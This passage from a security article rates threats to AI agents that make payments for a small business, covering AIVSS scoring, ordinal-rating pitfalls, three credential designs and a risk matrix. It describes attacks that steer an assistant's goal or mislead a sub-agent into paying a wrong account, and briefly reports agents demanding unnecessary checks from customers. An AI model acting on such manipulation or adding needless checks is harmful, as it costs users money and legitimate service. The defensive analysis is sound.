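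Another weakness of AIVSS is that its scores cluster near the top of the scale in OWASP's own examples, which makes them little help in choosing what to fix first. The ten sample flaws have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores all fall between 7.1 and 10.0. Seven are critical and three are high.

AIVSS is more useful for diagnosing where a risk comes from. In OWASP's lowest-scoring example, an attacker gradually shifts a long-running assistant's goal. The CVSS score is 2.1, and the agent's abilities add 5.0. OWASP concludes that in such cases developers should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, since patching the underlying flaw would achieve little.

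### Risk removed and function lost

None of these methods measures how much a mitigation burdens the user. Blocking all payments would give Ana excellent ratings, even though it would also block the legitimate ones. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (Alnour, Nuseibeh and colleagues, 2026) measures both security and the burden on users. It studies hospitals and industrial control systems rather than AI agents, but the problem is similar because someone may have taken over a valid session without the system detecting it.

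They multiply the likelihood that an attack still succeeds after login by its impact, which depends on what the session may do. They then calculate a penalty for lost function:

P = Σ w × [(1 − e) + β × e × t] / Σ w

The sum runs over every operation. The weight w is 0.9 for essential operations, 0.6 for useful ones and 0.3 for optional ones. The value of e is 1 if the operation stays available and 0 if not, and t measures how far the system has cut access to the data the operation uses. Because β is 0.75, restricting an operation always carries a smaller penalty than removing it.

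In one scenario, a doctor logs in from a café with a smartcard and fingerprint:

| Setting | Remaining risk | Lost function |
|---|---|---|
| No extra restrictions | 0.206 | 0 |
| All operations available, with less access to some records | 0.156 | 0.088 |
| Only the two essential operations available | 0.025 | 0.856 |

The middle setting removes about a quarter of the risk with little loss of function. Removing most of the remaining risk means losing nearly every function except reading results and diagnosing. Alnour and colleagues leave the choice to an administrator because risk and function have no common unit.

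For Ana, paying saved suppliers is essential, paying new ones directly is useful, and letting an agent cancel payments is optional. The weights add up to 1.8. Removing cancellation gives a loss of 0.3/1.8, or 0.17, and refusing unsaved suppliers gives a loss of 0.33. She would probably accept both restrictions.

The model did better than a fixed least-privilege policy in all six scenarios, but the comparison used the model's own measures of risk and function, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. Alnour and colleagues describe the risk values as a relative index, not as probabilities.

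They also take the highest risk among the attacks instead of an average, since an attacker needs only one to work. Ana's matrix should do the same, so one high row makes the overall rating high even if the other four are low.

### What multiplying ranks can hide

Likelihood and impact scores are *ordinal*: they put things in order without saying how far apart they are, like finishing positions in a race. Multiplying them can reverse the real order. Here is an invented example for a company much larger than Ana's, with scores from 1 to 5:

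| Risk | Likelihood × impact | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen signing key | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2% | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Duplicate payments | 4 × 3 = 12 | 30% | $20,000 | $6,000 |

The duplicate payments score higher even though the stolen key costs more than three times as much on average, because the impact score rises only from 3 to 5 for a fiftyfold increase in financial loss.

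The ranking can also depend on the arbitrary numbers given to the levels. If the levels are 1, 2 and 3 and the score is likelihood times impact, a risk with medium likelihood and medium impact scores 4, and one with low likelihood and high impact scores 3. Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 5 would keep them in the same order, but the second risk would score 5 and rank above the first. Anbiaee and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they use the product only to assign each risk to one of three categories, and both of these risks are medium.

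AIVSS is more sensitive to the numbers assigned to its ratings. An agent with four factors at full strength and the other six at zero has an F of 4, and one with all ten rated "partial" (0.5) has an F of 5. If "partial" were worth 0.3, the second agent's F would be 3 and the order would reverse. OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores because they are ordinal, but the formula itself adds up ten ordinal ratings.

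### Why use ranks anyway

The dollar figures depend on the 2% estimate, so they are less rigorous than they look. If the true chance of losing the key is 0.2%, the expected loss is $2,000 and the duplicate payments become the larger problem. Nobody has the incident data to distinguish 2% from 0.2% for agent systems. Expected losses also don't reflect that a company might survive fifty losses of $20,000 but not one of $1,000,000.

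Ranks with written criteria are quick to assign and make disagreements easy to find. If one reviewer rates a theft as unlikely and another as likely, they can check which criterion each applied. Ranks also work well for deciding who has to approve a release, which is how OWASP suggests using its risk tiers.

Ana can avoid most of the arithmetic problems by using a lookup table, stating losses in dollars and never adding up rows. Her scale might look like this, with dollar limits chosen to suit her business:

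| Level | Likelihood | Largest likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| High | An outsider or an ordinary fault can cause it with nothing else going wrong | Over $1,000 |
| Medium | One other thing has to go wrong, such as a break-in at an agent's machine, a person missing a warning, or an untested control failing | $100 to $1,000 |
| Low | A tested control has to fail, or someone has to break into the best-protected component | Under $100 |

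She can combine the two levels using the cut-offs from Anbiaee and colleagues. The rating is high if one level is high and the other is at least medium, low if one is low and the other is no higher than medium, and medium otherwise.

### The same payment under three designs

This scale can be used to compare three credential designs. The first is a plain bearer token with the label `payments:write`, which both agents share for an hour. The second is a chain like AIP's, with a $500 ceiling that the payment tool compares with each payment. In the third, every payment goes through a broker that ties short-lived tokens to each agent's identity and keeps a lasting record of used approvals. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker has no such record, so the third design adds one like Xu and colleagues'.

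The ratings assume that each design works as described, that Ana has no supplier list, and that nobody steals her phone. The words in brackets give likelihood, then impact.

| Row | Bearer token | AIP-style chain | Broker with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Medium (low, high) | Medium (low, high) | Medium (low, high) |
| Replay | High (high, high) | High (high, medium) | Low (low, medium) |
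| Scope inflation | High (high, high) | Medium (low, high) | Low (low, medium) |
| Impersonation | High (medium, high) | Medium (medium, medium) | Low (low, medium) |
| Misuse | High (high, high) | High (high, medium) | High (high, medium) |

The chain's medium rating for scope inflation holds only while the assistant creates one sub-agent. If it creates several, the rating goes back to high because AIP's ceilings apply to each token separately. Replay stays high under the chain because AIP keeps no record of used approvals.

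Misuse is rated high in all three columns because Ana can approve the doctored invoice under any of them, but the chain and the broker reduce the possible loss, as shown in brackets. If a developer uses the chain with AIP's simplest policy profile, which has no template for restricting the payee, a misled sub-agent could pay the wrong account even after Ana approved the right one.

### Mitigations that fail together

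The broker's three low ratings all depend on one program. Anyone who takes over that program can forge tokens, reuse approvals and pose as any agent, so all three ratings would become high at once.

Reviewers often miss this when they combine mitigations. Suppose that three checks each miss 10% of attacks, another invented figure. If they fail independently, an attack gets past all three with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But suppose that all three run on a server that an attacker controls 1% of the time. With s for that chance and p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the checks' own failure rates, the probability becomes:

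s + (1 − s) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%

That is eleven times the first answer. A fourth check on the same server would lower it only to about 1.0%, so the money would be better spent protecting the server or putting a check somewhere else.

When a login uses two factors, Alnour and colleagues average their effectiveness and add a bonus of 0.15, up to a maximum of 1, instead of multiplying. This avoids exaggerating the benefit, but it can score a combination lower than the stronger factor alone. For example, with invented values of 0.8 for a strong factor and 0.2 for a weak one, the combination scores 0.65. The formula also doesn't account for whether both factors are on the same phone.

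Guda and colleagues' system also has a shared failure point. They prove that their audit check passes a case exactly when all five of their rules hold. The proof assumes, among other things, that every tool call goes through one gate and that the log stores each event before the action proceeds. A call that bypasses the gate never reaches the log and leaves no gap in the numbering, so the audit can still pass the case.

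To find such dependencies, a reviewer can list what each mitigation needs in order to work. Ana's list has several repeats:

| Component | Mitigations that depend on it | Rows affected |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation server | Approval page, token exchange, supplier list, record of used approvals, nightly comparison of tokens | All five |
| Payment tool | Checks on the signature, scope, agent's key and used approvals | Forgery, replay, scope inflation, impersonation |
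| Ana's phone | Her approval of payments, extra permissions and new suppliers | Scope inflation, impersonation, misuse |
| 256-bit elliptic curves | The sub-agent's DPoP proofs and, usually, passkeys | Replay, impersonation |

The last line matters because these curves have been in doubt since early December. If Valsorda's reading is right, switching the server's tokens to another algorithm would leave two other defences relying on the weakened one.

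Ana needs at least one control that shares none of these components. Her bank can provide one by capping payments from the tool at $1,000 a day and alerting her accountant after each payment. The cap would still hold if someone took over the server, the tool or her phone, provided that raising it requires more than the phone. Alerts sent to Ana instead of the accountant would reach a thief who had her phone. If her invoices rarely exceed $1,000, the tool will still do almost everything she needs.

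### Ana's completed matrix

The cap limits Ana's loss from any threat in the matrix to $1,000 before her accountant has a chance to stop the payments, so every impact is medium. The likelihoods are also medium for now, because nobody has run the five tests on her system.

Each row needs an owner, who keeps the assumption true and repeats the test when something changes. Ana accepts the ratings because it is her money. OWASP recommends reassessing when the system changes, when new kinds of attack appear and at regular intervals. Guda and colleagues' experience supports the regular reviews. Their worst failures included an outdated policy that made agents demand unnecessary checks from customers, and logs that nobody could match to decisions. Internal audit found problems of this kind that attack tests missed.

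| Attack | Mitigation | Assumption | Evidence | Residual rating | Owner | Review when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Prevents: the tool accepts one algorithm and only keys it already holds. Detects: nightly comparison of tokens. | The server signs with RSA and keeps its key in a hardware module. | A proof for the signature scheme | Medium; low if the test passes | Server's operator | The key or algorithm changes, or researchers report an attack on it |
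| Replay | Prevents: one payment per approval; retries reach the bank with the same key; the token works only with the sub-agent's key. | All copies of the tool share one record, and the bank honours the key. | Xu and colleagues' 12,000 forced crashes, on other software | Medium; low if the test passes | Tool's operator | The bank or database changes, or someone restores a backup |
| Scope inflation | Prevents: the server compares each token with its parent, and the tool checks every argument. Limits: a maximum for each task. | The server handles missing fields correctly, and the agents can't use each other's keys. | The subset rule, which is only as good as the server's comparison | Medium, even if the test passes | Server's operator | An agent gets a new kind of permission or creates more sub-agents |
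| Impersonation | Prevents: passkey, registered agent keys, fixed tool address. Detects: the assistant confirms each payment with the bank. | Only Ana can unlock her phone, and one company runs both agents. | Anbiaee and colleagues' test with two tools of the same name | Medium, even if the test passes | Assistant's developer | Ana changes her phone, another company takes over an agent, or the client software changes |
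| Misuse of a valid credential | Prevents: the server refuses accounts that aren't on the supplier list. Limits: each approval covers one fixed payment. | Ana phones the supplier before saving an account, and the agents can't edit the list. | Kodathala's list blocked seven of seven attempts; Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 24% to 55% of unsafe requests | Medium, even if the test passes | Ana | A supplier changes its account, or the agents get a new model, prompt or payment route |

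If a test failed, the row's likelihood would rise to high, and even a medium impact would then give it a high rating. Ana's developers shouldn't release the system until they have fixed the problem in that row.

Passing the tests lowers only the risks of forgery and replay. In the other three rows, one human mistake is still enough for the threat to succeed: Ana grants an agent too much authority, someone learns her PIN and takes her phone, or she saves a false account without phoning the supplier. A one-day wait before the first payment to any new account would help with the last two, because it would give her accountant time to question the account. Ana would have to decide whether that is worth paying some new suppliers a day late.
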